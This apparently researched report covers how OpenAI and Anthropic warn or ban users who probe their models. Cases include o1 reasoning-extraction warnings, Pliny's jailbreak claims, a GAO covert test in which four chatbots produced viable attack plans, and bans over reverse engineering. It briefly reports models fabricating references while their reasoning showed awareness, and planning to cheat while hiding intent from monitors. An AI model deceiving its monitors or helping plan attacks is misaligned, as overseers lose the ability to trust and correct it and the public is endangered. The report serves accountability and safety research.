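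Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI's Latest Threats Make a Mockery of Its Claims to Openness* accepts that OpenAI could reasonably hide the raw text by default, since some users might find it disturbing, but argues that people who ask directly should be free to take that risk. At most, it says, OpenAI might warn them about the content and have them sign a waiver. This would address the risk of upsetting users but would not prevent copying, because a competitor could sign the waiver too.

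The safety argument for hidden reasoning has become stronger since the launch. When it released the full o1 in December, OpenAI (2024) described an early trial that used GPT-4o to check for deception in o1-preview's reasoning and answers on about 100,000 synthetic prompts. GPT-4o flagged 0.17% of the responses. In some of these, a user had asked for references and the model made them up, although its reasoning indicated that they were invented. Someone who saw only the answer could not have told this from an unintentional error.

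In March 2025, OpenAI reported that the hidden reasoning of its models often contains explicit plans to cheat on a task, and that another model can detect these plans by reading it. It also found that strong training against such reasoning can lead a model to keep misbehaving while hiding its intent. These findings support OpenAI's 2024 decision not to clean up the reasoning for public view.

The monitoring argument is weaker support for keeping the raw reasoning from researchers, and weaker still for warning people who mention it, because a user's question does not retrain the model. OpenAI could answer that frequent leaks would put pressure on the company to make the reasoning presentable, which would spoil it for monitoring. But the launch post doesn't make that argument, and the argument would justify blocking a prompt more easily than threatening the person who wrote it.

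The commercial reason explains the warnings better. Anyone distilling o1's reasoning has to get the model to reveal it, so a filter for such requests is an obvious defense. Microsoft's later use of the word "distillation" suggests that the filter was meant at least partly to prevent it. But a competitor would need a very large number of answers, and Goodside was flagged after a single prompt. OpenAI could have threatened only the accounts that sent such requests in bulk. Most of the people who complained in September 2024 would then probably never have received a warning.

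OpenAI's weakest claim was that users who asked about o1's hidden reasoning were circumventing safeguards. Its launch post never said that the hidden reasoning was a safeguard or that asking about it broke a rule. Users had little reason to infer either, since the company attributed its decision to hide the reasoning partly to competitive advantage.

There is less evidence that the warnings stopped any safety work. Figueroa did not say he would give up testing, and the coverage mentions no abandoned project. The research most at risk was on whether a model's reasoning reflects how it really reaches its answers, which OpenAI called an open question. Outsiders could not study that in o1 without seeing its hidden reasoning, and asking for it could bring a warning.

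### Microsoft's notices in 2025 and the rules in 2026

The filter was still flagging customers a year later. Alex Powell, whose company used OpenAI's models through Azure, posted on Microsoft's support forum on September 26, 2025, after receiving a notice that restricted the company's use of a model for 24 hours. Powell said their prompts had not changed recently and asked which one had caused the violation. The notice didn't identify the prompt, but warned that Microsoft might take further action, including suspending the affected resource or the whole subscription, if the company failed to fix the problem within a day.

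Microsoft stated the rule more clearly than OpenAI had in its emails. In its notice, Microsoft listed the output of raw reasoning, along with dangerous biological content, among the things its safeguards were meant to prevent. On October 8, a forum moderator relayed that Microsoft's product team would restore the resource the next day. The team advised removing phrases such as "think step by step" and "explain your reasoning" from the company's prompts. "Think step by step" had been standard advice for getting better answers from older models, so a company could break the rule by keeping its old instructions.

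Another Azure customer explained in a 2025 GitHub discussion (Messatsu92, *Enabling Reasoning Steps Feature in Compliance with AUP*) that its internal chatbot displayed reasoning steps so that staff in regulated work could see why the model had reached a conclusion. The company turned the display off after Microsoft contacted it about violations.

Someone who seems to have been writing for the provider replied that customers could show their users the summaries that came with each answer, but should not try to get the raw reasoning behind them. The respondent called phrases like "show me your thought process" unnecessary, since the summaries were available anyway, and said the phrases were "seen as a way to gain access" to the hidden text. This reply, which came more than a year after the first emails, is the most direct public explanation of why an innocent request could count as a violation.

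OpenAI has since retired o1-preview and o1-mini from its API. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists monitoring of the reasoning among the layers of protection the company uses for AI agents. As of November 2026, OpenAI's help page listing its reasons for warnings still doesn't specify whether asking a model about its reasoning counts as bypassing a safeguard.

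## Jailbreakers and evaluators banned by OpenAI and Anthropic

None of the testers named in the coverage of OpenAI's o1 warnings seems to have lost an account. Less than seven months later, OpenAI banned a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator, then restored his access after about a day. Anthropic has since banned a security professional, who says the company left an appeal unanswered for almost two months. It also banned two software developers, who regained access within hours. One developer's own posts don't support a later claim that he was banned for testing another company's model.

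### Pliny's ban and OpenAI's admission of error

Pliny is a pseudonymous hacker known for publishing jailbreaks. On April 1, 2025, OpenAI closed his account, citing "violent activity" and "weapons creation". He contacted someone at the company. Access returned about a day later, with an email that described his organization as "incorrectly deactivated". (An organization, in OpenAI's vocabulary, is the account through which a customer uses the API.)

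The story, including the wording of the messages, comes from Pliny. It was probably not an April Fools' joke, despite the date, because a joke would hardly have needed a second email the next day. If that email is genuine, OpenAI admitted a mistake, which Midjourney is not known to have done for Southen or Boucher.

In the first message, OpenAI accused Pliny of violence and making weapons, whereas in the o1 emails, which objected to jailbreaking itself, it accused users of "attempting to circumvent safeguards". So he was probably flagged for the subject of his prompts, or of the model's answers, and not for getting past a safeguard. Jailbreakers often ask for dangerous material because safeguards are supposed to withhold it. But the quoted words don't identify a prompt, and Pliny may not know which one it was.

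"Incorrectly deactivated" is harder to interpret. OpenAI may have meant that a classifier had flagged harmless text. Or the classifier may have correctly flagged harmful text, and a person who reviewed the account recognized that the user was a jailbreaker. OpenAI may also send the same sentence to everyone who gets an account back. The second explanation seems most likely because Pliny jailbreaks models as a hobby, but no public information rules out the others.

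The words Pliny quoted from the email don't exempt him from OpenAI's rule against bypassing safeguards. The same classifier could have flagged him again if he had sent similar prompts later.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much his contact there helped. He waited a day, compared with weeks for one banned o1 developer, but the developer's ban may have come from a fault that took longer to find.

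### The dispute over Fable 5

Pliny's next well-documented clash was with Anthropic, which released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, after extensive internal and external red-teaming. Anthropic had designed the model to hand over to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 in sensitive areas such as hacking and biology. Pliny soon announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he claimed to have obtained useful information on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted screenshots and what he presented as the model's system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives it.

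Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a real jailbreak. It said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It said a true jailbreak must defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Those safeguards are classifiers that run separately from the model. The company said a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had bypassed them to produce truly dangerous content.

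The dispute was partly about the meaning of "jailbreak". Anthropic didn't deny that users can overcome the model's own refusals, and called this a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. Overcoming those refusals may be enough to count as a jailbreak under the usual, looser definition. The definition could matter to testers because Anthropic's usage policy forbids unauthorized jailbreaking, and a company can apply a broad definition when it enforces a rule and a narrow one when it talks to the press. There is no evidence that Anthropic did so here.

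No public record has turned up of any action by Anthropic against Pliny's account.

Headlines that month about a "ban" on Fable 5 refer to Anthropic cutting off Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, for every user on June 12. Pliny would have lost access to Fable 5 then whatever he had posted. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) attributes the cutoff to a White House directive against foreign nationals using the models. According to a notice written for Claude and reproduced by Willison (2026), the Commerce Department lifted the export controls on June 30 and Anthropic restored both models the next day.

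### A security professional's unanswered appeal

Anthropic banned the blogger chasepd, who had used Claude regularly for about a year, without warning or a specific explanation. The only source is chasepd's blog post, *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem*. The post is undated but was online by March 21, 2026. In it, chasepd dates the ban to about two months earlier, so Anthropic issued it no later than about January 2026.

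chasepd used Claude for code review, security documentation, general research and threat modeling, which means working out how an attacker might approach a system. Some of the work was closer to hacking. Claude occasionally helped with bug bounties and with difficult steps on Hack The Box, a training service that gives people deliberately vulnerable machines to break into. By chasepd's account, all of this was legal and within Anthropic's terms. It was also work on other systems, so chasepd counts as a security researcher, not a red-teamer.

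The ban covered the Claude website, the desktop app and the API. Anthropic also blocked chasepd's phone number, which prevented chasepd from registering again. It refunded the subscription but not the money left in the API account.

chasepd appealed and had received only an automated message almost two months later. In it, Anthropic cited "violations of our terms of service" and mentioned the refund. chasepd was still waiting when the post went up, and no later outcome has come to light.

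chasepd blames the security work. That's a reasonable guess, but there is little to support it, since chasepd had been doing the same things throughout the subscription and couldn't say why Anthropic would object on that particular day. The reasons for bans that Anthropic lists on its support site include repeated violations of the usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported country or region, and breaches of the terms of service. The message to chasepd could describe almost anything on that list. The security researchers whom OpenAI banned for "cyber abuse" at least learned the category.

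The ban on chasepd may also have been an error. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* describes a wave of mistaken automatic bans in January 2026, as Anthropic tried to stop outside tools from running on Claude subscriptions. The timing may fit, but chasepd writes about discovering alternatives to Anthropic's own tools only after the ban, so the crackdown is not an obvious explanation.

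If the security work caused the ban, the practice hacking is more likely to have triggered it than the rest. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, as it stood in October 2026, lets all users do threat modeling and secure code review with the generally available models. It warns that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation (checking that a flaw can be used in an attack). A Hack The Box exercise involves many of the same steps as a real break-in, and a classifier may have trouble recognizing that the target is a practice machine. However, these rules are about blocked requests, and they date from at least eight months after the ban.

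A few weeks into the wait, chasepd noticed that Anthropic had launched what the post calls an appeals form for security professionals, and took it as a sign that the company had caught many others by mistake. This may have been Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form, though nothing confirms this. Security professionals use that form to ask for looser blocks on their requests, and it doesn't mention banned accounts. Appeals against bans go through another form, which users can open only while logged in to the banned account. Anthropic promises to reply "as soon as we can" but gives no deadline.

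chasepd also suspected that Anthropic is more lenient toward security work done on an employer's business account. That may be true of individual requests, but a business account is no protection against a ban, as Belo's 60-odd users found out in April.

The ban affected chasepd less than it first seemed to. Claude models were still available through OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models from many developers, and chasepd found other models that did similar work far more cheaply. A banned red-teamer could perhaps keep testing Claude models this way, but not the Claude app, which most of the public uses. Using a reseller might also be risky, because it isn't clear whether Anthropic would treat it as evading the ban.

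### The "evaluation harness" ban of August 2026

The claim that Anthropic banned someone in August 2026 for using an evaluation harness traces back to posts by the developer Alex Getman, which concern a different kind of harness. An evaluation harness is software that runs a model through many tests and scores the results. Researchers use such software to compare models from different companies, so it would be alarming if Anthropic banned people for using it.

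"Harness" also means the program around a model that lets it read files, run commands and use other tools. Getman was using Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for software developers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in place of Claude. King of Computer Media's *Developer Points Claude Code at GPT-5.6, Gets His Account Suspended by Anthropic* (2026) quotes his posts and summarizes a technical report he published afterwards.

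Developers had been discussing this arrangement since July 11, when Theo Browne demonstrated it on X. Tibo Sottiaux, an OpenAI employee, posted instructions the next day. Its main appeal was the price. The version of GPT-5.6 in the instructions cost $5 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $30 per million of output, compared with $10 and $50 for Claude's flagship. Getman used a cheaper version. He left Claude Code unmodified and ran a small program on his computer that passed Claude Code's requests to OpenAI.

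On August 8, Getman's last request through that program ended at 16:46:49, and Anthropic's suspension notice arrived at 16:47. He filed an appeal and posted about the ban on X, tagging Sottiaux and the account for Claude developers. He also published his whole setup on the code-sharing site GitHub, warning others not to try it until he knew what had happened. A few hours later he had his account back and wrote that he would probably keep paying for both companies' products.

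The two accounts of Anthropic's explanation conflict. A company representative reportedly attributed the ban to a false positive by an automated classifier and said that Anthropic doesn't ban people for using a harness with other models. But King of Computer Media wrote on August 12 that Anthropic had never given a reason. The site may have missed a reply in a long thread on X. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, was involved in an online dispute about these workarounds, so the company was talking to developers about them.

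A false positive is plausible because at most 71 seconds passed between Getman's last request and the notice, which is very little time for a person to investigate. But Getman had sent earlier requests, and a review could have begun with one of those.

It is less certain that the GPT-5.6 setup caused the ban, because the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic would not normally have seen them. Claude Code might have revealed the setup in another way. According to King of Computer Media, developers found in April that Claude Code was checking users' time zones, comparing the address of any intermediary server with a list of Chinese companies' domains, and sending Anthropic the result in disguised form. Getman's intermediary ran on his own machine and would not have matched that list. Perhaps the classifier reacted to something else on the account and the timing was a coincidence.

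Getman was trying a cheaper way to work, not evaluating a model, so he doesn't count as a banned tester. No separate ban over an evaluation harness is known.

The closest known example of an evaluator losing access is OpenAI. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access in August 2025. OpenAI had reportedly been using Claude for benchmarking and safety tests. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product, train a competing model or reverse engineer Claude. A competitor that compares Claude with its own models can use the results in a safety report, but it can also use them to improve its product, which Anthropic has an obvious reason to care about. Anthropic has less reason to object to independent evaluators who aren't working for a competitor.

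### Peter Steinberger's morning without Claude

Peter Steinberger, a developer rather than a tester, created OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. *Anthropic Temporarily Bans OpenClaw Creator From Accessing Claude* (Speak, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended his account early on April 10, 2026, citing "suspicious activity". He posted a screenshot of the notice on X and said it would now be harder to keep OpenClaw working with Claude. The post drew attention, and he regained access later that morning. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic briefly suspended OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger’s account for suspicious activity* (2026) adds that an Anthropic engineer had replied publicly, offering to help.

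The ban looked bad for Anthropic. A week earlier, it had announced that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover use through tools such as OpenClaw, and that users of those tools would have to pay separately through the API. Steinberger had complained publicly that this came suspiciously soon after Anthropic added similar features to Cowork, its own agent. He also worked for OpenAI by then. King of Computer Media reports that he had already switched to API billing, as the new rule required, when Anthropic banned him.

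Still, there's no direct evidence that anyone at Anthropic singled him out. King of Computer Media reports that Getman, who had no comparable quarrel with the company, received the same notice four months later. Anthropic told both men that an internal investigation had found suspicious signals on their accounts. It could have sent a form letter to someone it had chosen deliberately, but identical wording and a reversal within hours fit an automated mistake better than a grudge.

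### How much fame and contacts mattered

Pliny and Steinberger were well known, and both had help from inside the company. Pliny asked for it, while an engineer offered it to Steinberger where readers of his post could see. Getman's reputation is harder to judge, but he complained during an argument that many developers were already following. All three regained access within about a day. chasepd describes filing an ordinary appeal and, almost two months later, had received only the automated message.

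So public attention may have mattered more than fame itself, and it also seems to have mattered more than knowing whom to ask. In April 2026, a company whose staff talked to Claude about farming lost its team account. It tried to reach Anthropic through several channels, including a private message to an employee who had joined a discussion on X about a similar ban. No one answered, according to the company's Hacker News post, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*. Its separate API account kept working and it received a renewal bill, although the ban had locked out the administrators who could have checked the charges. The company may have received a reply after it wrote the post.

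Other factors could explain the difference in speed. Getman had filed an appeal as well as posting on X, and the appeal alone might have worked. Anthropic reports that it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and most of those users can't have been famous. Steinberger's case was also probably easier to decide, since a reviewer could quickly see that he was a real developer with a paid account. Clearing chasepd would have meant reading requests about breaking into computers and judging whether they were innocent.

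The cases that become public are also a skewed sample. Reporters notice both the ban of a well-known person and the return of the account, which makes a quick reversal look typical. Unknown users have little reason to write about a ban that is lifted after a day, but may well blog about one if they hear nothing for two months. Both tendencies exaggerate the advantage of being famous.

The comparison rests on four individuals and one company, and two of the five were still waiting when they last wrote. OpenAI banned Pliny, the only one who was red-teaming an AI model, and Anthropic banned the other four. These cases make it plausible that publicity speeds up a review, but they are far too few to estimate by how much or to predict how either company would treat an unknown red-teamer.

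## The account ban in the US government's covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan an attack. One of the companies behind the chatbots afterwards banned an account GAO had opened for the test, apparently without knowing that the user was a government investigator. GAO's report does not name the company, but it is the strongest evidence for any of the public cases, partly because the agency published its methods.

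### How GAO ran the test

GAO mostly reviews the work of government. Kevin Walsh, a GAO official, described the chatbot study as something of a departure, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). But the agency had used covert methods before. GAO's *Investigative Operations* (2007) describes "red team" tests it carried out on federal agencies without notifying them.

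Senator Maggie Hassan requested the study. GAO chose the four platforms because they were the most used as of April 2026. It developed two attack scenarios with experts, one meant to cause mass casualties and the other economic damage, and randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. It ran one test per platform and published the results with each platform identified by a letter from A to D.

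*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) gives more detail from the full report. The investigators used individual accounts and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They started with free accounts and later paid for Claude Pro, Google AI Pro and SuperGrok because they needed higher usage limits. They planned to end each test once the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours if it did not.

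All four platforms produced such information in under 12 hours. GAO checked it through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged it viable, meaning that a person could probably carry out a plan based on it. GAO did not verify every step because of safety and time constraints. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that the investigators found some mistakes in the material.

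### What happened to the accounts

According to Brinsa, GAO's prepared prompts failed on all four platforms. GAO writes that in each case its prompts triggered safeguards "such as denial, removal of information, or suspending accounts". Its results table combines these responses in a single row, with a yes for every platform, so the table alone doesn't show whether one company suspended an account or all four did.

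Brinsa treats the account suspension and the chat deletions as separate events. One company suspended the covert account after testing had ended. Two other companies deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO could not tell whether the safeguards had done this or something had gone wrong. The evidence for a ban comes from GAO itself, but the sequence of events comes from Brinsa's reading of GAO's report. "Suspending" could also mean a temporary block rather than a ban.

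If the deletions were deliberate, three of the four companies took action on the investigators' accounts after the test, but only one did if they were errors. GAO's uncertainty suggests that neither company involved clearly explained the missing text.

Losing part of a chat history can hurt a tester almost as much as a ban, because the history may be the only proof of what the model wrote. GAO evidently had copies of some outputs, since its report reproduces edited versions of them. A tester who relied on the app to store the conversation could have lost the finding.

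### The companies' replies

GAO interviewed officials from all four companies and printed their written comments. All four said their products had improved since the test. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release.

Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system and said it took the finding seriously, but Mascaro reports that the company could not verify GAO's results. It also disputed the comparison between the models. In comments quoted by FedScoop, Anthropic said it designs its safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated" and therefore uses several layers. A ban can be one of those layers, since it can take effect after the model has given an answer it should have refused.

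OpenAI gave the most specific reply, saying it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three (less than 1%) fell short of its current policy expectations. Despite that low rate, GAO still got what it wanted from ChatGPT.

There are at least two ways to reconcile the results. GAO notes that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Answers that each look acceptable could therefore be dangerous in combination, which is how Brinsa interprets OpenAI's figure. Alternatively, the three bad answers may have contained most of what the investigators needed. OpenAI's count also uses the company's current standards, which may differ from those in force in the spring.

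Walsh described a similar discussion with a company he didn't name. Its representatives had reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and said the model gave benign answers to a third, refused a third, and steered the user toward something less harmful in the rest. Walsh said this was "almost showing off their safeguards". The company may have been OpenAI, since the totals are close, but Walsh did not confirm it.

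Whichever company it was, its figures imply about 100 refusals for one undercover user. A system that judges each answer separately would count every refusal as a success. Reviewing the whole account would show that the user had asked for forbidden things about 100 times and was still asking. That pattern is a fairly strong reason to look more closely, but a thorough red-teamer's account would show it too.

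None of the replies that Mascaro quotes mentions the banned account.

### A ban that came after the answers

The investigators already had the information when the company banned the account, and closing an account can't retrieve text that the user has read or copied. If the user had been planning a real attack, the company would have been relying on the chatbot's refusals to prevent the harm, and those had failed.

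However, GAO's stopping rule made a late ban likely, so the test does not show that bans are useless. The investigators stopped once they had potentially feasible information, so a company that needed a day to review the account would always have been too late. A real attacker might have come back over the following weeks with questions about whatever was unclear or went wrong, and a ban would at least have interrupted that. A late flag could also give the police time to act, if the company contacted them. The test shows that the safeguards failed to withhold the information in the first 12 hours, but it did not measure how much a ban hinders someone who needs help for longer.

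The delay may even be a sign of care. Automated systems can act within seconds, but a person who has to read hundreds of messages in context needs more time. Anthropic's ban of Alex Getman, reportedly a false positive, came within 71 seconds of one of his requests. The company in GAO's test acted more slowly and, given what it could see, had much better reason for its ban. Two cases can't establish that slower decisions are more accurate, but a company that wants to ban users before its chatbot gives a harmful answer will have to decide on less evidence.

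A tester can finish a set of experiments without a warning and still lose the account afterwards. The ban had little effect on GAO, which had finished its test, but an independent researcher in the same position could no longer have used the account to check the company's claim that its product had improved.

A ban partway through the test could also have distorted GAO's results. If a company had closed the account after two hours and GAO had stopped there, the platform would have looked safer than the others, even though an attacker might have tried again with a new account. If GAO had opened another account, it would have been evading a ban.

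### The case for banning the investigators

The company arguably did what the public would want. It apparently saw an ordinary customer asking for help with an attack and continuing after the model refused. It could not have known that the customer worked for GAO, Congress's auditor, because GAO had designed the test to hide that. If the customer had been a terrorist and the company had left the account open, the public would probably not have accepted the excuse that the requests might have been research.

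Hassan also responded to the study by criticizing the safeguards as too weak. She warned that a terrorist could do what GAO had done, and called on Congress to act. Given that concern, the company that banned the account is less troubling than the one that, according to Brinsa, neither closed an account nor deleted anything after the test.

This argument is persuasive, and it makes the ban poor evidence that AI companies are hostile to research. Midjourney banned Reid Southen within hours of his posts, when it could have known who he was and what he had published. Here the tester was undercover, and GAO did not release its findings until November 18, months after the test, so the company could hardly have been retaliating for criticism.

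GAO lists account suspensions among the safeguards that its prompts triggered, so it evidently believed that the prompts caused the ban. The company could still have learned of the test from GAO, which has described a practice of briefing officials after a covert operation to tell them about the test and share the results (GAO 2007). If GAO did the same here and the company closed the account only afterwards, the ban would not show whether the company can detect misuse.

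The ban was only partly a false positive. The investigators were legitimate users, but the company was right about what they had typed. A better classifier would not have helped, because the information that made the requests legitimate was not in the conversation. GAO could have supplied it afterwards with one official letter. An unknown researcher would have had much more trouble proving that the same prompts were harmless.

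Governments can also test models with the developers' cooperation. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) describes an arrangement for officials to examine new models. It reports that developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards so that a government center can look for national security risks. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute similar versions, along with prototypes of its safeguards and internal policy guidance, and Anthropic gave American and British government researchers access to Claude and its classifier system.

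Such testers can study a model in more depth than GAO could, and have little reason to fear a ban. But they can't learn how safeguards respond to a member of the public by testing a model with those safeguards removed, and a company that has invited them is unlikely to enforce its usual rules against them. Somebody has to pose as a dangerous customer to find out whether a company notices one. A ban is then one of the test's results, and GAO's findings would have been more worrying if all four accounts had stayed open.

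### Which company acted, and on what signal

GAO's letters conceal which company banned the account, and because GAO assigned the scenarios at random, readers can't infer the company from the type of attack. The companies' replies don't help much either. OpenAI could count its responses, but a company may keep an account's records even after closing the account. Anthropic could not verify the findings, perhaps because it could not find the conversations, because GAO had not given it enough detail, or for some other reason.

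Even if GAO had named the company, one test per platform would not be enough to rank the companies. A company that did nothing about one scenario might have closed the account over the other, and the same prompts might have led to a different outcome on another day.

The trigger for the ban is just as uncertain. A classifier may have flagged a particular prompt, an answer or the accumulated refusals, or a person may have read the conversation. Something unrelated to the prompts, such as the undercover identity's registration or payment details, could also have looked suspicious. GAO attributed the ban to its prompts, but like any other user, it could see only the company's action against the account.

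There is no known appeal or reinstatement. GAO had little reason to ask for the account back once it had finished testing, and to appeal in the invented customer's name, it would have had to either reveal the disguise or lie to the company's reviewers. The case therefore provides no evidence about how the company would have treated a tester who came forward and explained.

Some of the missing details may still become public. Hassan takes over as chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027 and plans to devote one of its first hearings to AI risks. Senators could ask the four companies which of them closed the account, what alerted that company, and how long it took to act.

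## Security researchers banned for "cyber abuse"

OpenAI has also banned or warned people for "cyber abuse" when they were using its models to study other products, such as televisions. Unlike GAO's investigators, who were testing the chatbots themselves, these people weren't red-teamers, but they were subject to the same enforcement. One of them, a security researcher called log4j, posted an email in which OpenAI admitted banning him by mistake.

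### The ban over a Samsung television

In October 2026, log4j was reverse engineering his own television, a 2025 Samsung. Reverse engineering means taking a product apart to learn how it works without the maker's designs. A television's software normally comes as machine code, which people can barely read. A researcher extracts the code from the device, decompiles it into something like the original program, and then works out what the program does. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can do much of this work.

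In *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio*, Borja (2026) reports log4j's claims that Samsung's televisions used AI to collect audio and screenshots for targeting advertisements, tracked which ads people skipped, and could use a connected soundbar as a makeshift microphone. The bounty hunter joked that he had "finally found a company that truly listens to its customers".

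Most of the dates come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), which reproduces log4j's posts. Log4j published his work on the television about October 21. On October 23 he wrote that OpenAI had closed his account for "Cyber Abuse". He said he had lost about $500 in credit and the resets he had saved up.

log4j denied ever using OpenAI's models to find or exploit vulnerabilities. He had done "only local reverse engineering which tripped daybreak", he wrote. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*, describes Daybreak as OpenAI's program for access to its hacking abilities, together with the safeguards around them. OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* divides the access into Blue, for defensive work, and Red, for advanced testing that the target's owner has authorized. log4j was naming the system that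 he thought had caught him. Nothing he posted shows that OpenAI told him which request it objected to.

On November 3, log4j posted a screenshot of a new email from OpenAI. The company said it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access, apologized, and told him he could go on using its services without interruption. He had been without the account for 11 days. The parts of the email that 凤凰网 quotes don't mention the $500, though a restored account would presumably include its balance.

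The ban came two days after log4j's findings. An automated flag is the more likely cause, since OpenAI reportedly banned at least one other person for similar work earlier that month, but the attention could have led someone at OpenAI to look at the account. The timing resembles Midjourney's treatment of Southen and Boucher, though retaliation makes little sense here because the findings embarrassed Samsung, not OpenAI.

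### How much the apology admits

log4j's own posts are the source for the ban, the reason given, the loss and the apology. OpenAI has published no account of the case. Reports a week later, including Cornelißen's, still described the ban without mentioning that he had his access back.

If the email is genuine, it is good evidence that OpenAI reversed the ban and called it an error, but not of what the error was. According to 凤凰网, the email didn't mention reverse engineering or any change of policy. OpenAI had also used the words "incorrectly deactivated" to Pliny, who did quite different work, jailbreaking. On OpenAI's forum, a student still locked out after a June 5, 2026 ban wrote in *Account Suspension Appeal* that many people caught in the same apparent system glitch had already received the "we incorrectly deactivated your account" email.

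So the sentence is probably a standard one that OpenAI sends when it restores an account, whatever went wrong. log4j still can't be sure he can safely use Codex on his next device.

### "Mostly accidental"

On October 26, Eric S. Raymond, the programmer who wrote *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, attacked the AI companies' safety policies on X. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer who posts as "roon", replied with the clearest public statement about reverse engineering. He said that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", that "there is no prohibition against reverse engineering with codex", and that a fix was coming.

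In *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, an article for the news site 404 Media, Koebler (2026) takes this to mean that OpenAI is not supposed to restrict accounts over reverse engineering. That is the natural reading, but "blocks" could also refer to refused requests, and "mostly" means that OpenAI may have intended some of them. Gogineni didn't mention log4j, who waited another eight days for his account.

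Cornelißen looked for an official statement or a change in OpenAI's rules and found neither. 凤凰网 therefore goes too far when it treats the reply as OpenAI's official position and tells researchers they can reverse engineer whatever they like, short of malicious attacks. One engineer's post is useful evidence of what OpenAI intends, but it doesn't bind the staff who review accounts, and a banned user probably couldn't rely on it as a contract term.

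Gogineni's later comments didn't clarify the position. He had earlier said that OpenAI had no ban on reverse engineering, but when the technology blogger Andrew Curran welcomed the news that OpenAI had withdrawn such a ban, Gogineni answered "Good".

### The other reports

log4j's is the only one of these cases with a known beginning and end. VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) adds two from posts on X. On October 12, a Chinese-speaking user reported losing a four-year-old account after trying Codex with Reverse Engineer Anything (REA), a tool that helps AI agents take apart software and devices. On November 2, a developer reported a "Cyber Abuse" warning from Codex after a security review of the developer's own code.

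REA had started a craze for this kind of work. Koebler describes people putting new operating systems on their smart televisions, turning baby monitors into AI assistants, and reviving gadgets their makers had abandoned. He reports that other users who asked Codex to reverse engineer hardware, or their own code, said OpenAI had warned them or restricted their accounts.

Koebler cites a post by Raymond for the restrictions. It is unclear whether OpenAI had limited Raymond's own account or he was protesting restrictions on others. Matthew Berman, who makes videos about AI, said in July 2026 that an account had been flagged. A flag isn't a ban, so his report suggests at most that the trouble started before the autumn.

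Some people who received these notices weren't doing security work. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer of ordinary business software describes getting the same kind of warning. The developer mentions logins, data exports, backups and administrative tools as features that developers routinely build. Attackers who break into a company also want its logins, exports and backups, which may be why the classifier flagged the developer's work. The developer explained the whole project in an appeal, but OpenAI didn't identify the prompt or rule behind the warning in its reply.

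OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many accounts it restricted over reverse engineering or whether it would return them all, so nobody outside the company can say how common these restrictions were. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) counted dozens of complaints about false positives on Codex's public bug tracker as early as April, but most were about the software misclassifying a request, which is much less serious than losing an account.

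### Restrictions that fall short of a ban

Users who complain of a "restricted" account may still be able to use it. Vaughan described three layers of protection in Codex as of April. The model could refuse a request. A classifier could send a suspicious request to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model. After repeated flags, OpenAI could send all of the account's requests to GPT-5.2 until the user joined its Trusted Access program or the restriction expired.

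OpenAI began running extra checks with the later GPT-5.6. After a burst of requests that its software flags as risky, OpenAI may check every request from the account for a while, including those unrelated to security. Activity in Codex can slow down the same person's ChatGPT, and new risky requests extend the checks. For programmers using the API, OpenAI describes limits that last seven days unless its support staff lift them sooner. These measures are all milder than log4j's loss of the whole account with no end date.

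Most Claude users who complained that autumn had been refused an answer but kept their accounts. Koebler quotes a thread on REA's Discord server titled "Claude is refusing to decompile anything" and a popular Reddit post saying that "the dream is dead". VPNLab found reports of bans only for Codex. Anthropic does ban people, as it did chasepd and Belo, but nobody has tied either ban to REA.

According to Cornelißen, when a classifier flags a request to a Fable model or Opus 5.5 as related to cybersecurity, Claude Code reruns it on the older Opus 4.8 and keeps using that model until the user switches back. In its announcement of Fable 5.2, Anthropic lists analyzing vulnerabilities in compiled programs among the affected tasks, which is close to the core of reverse engineering. Anthropic warns in its documentation that security exercises will often trigger the switch on the first request, and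 says this is "not an account flag".

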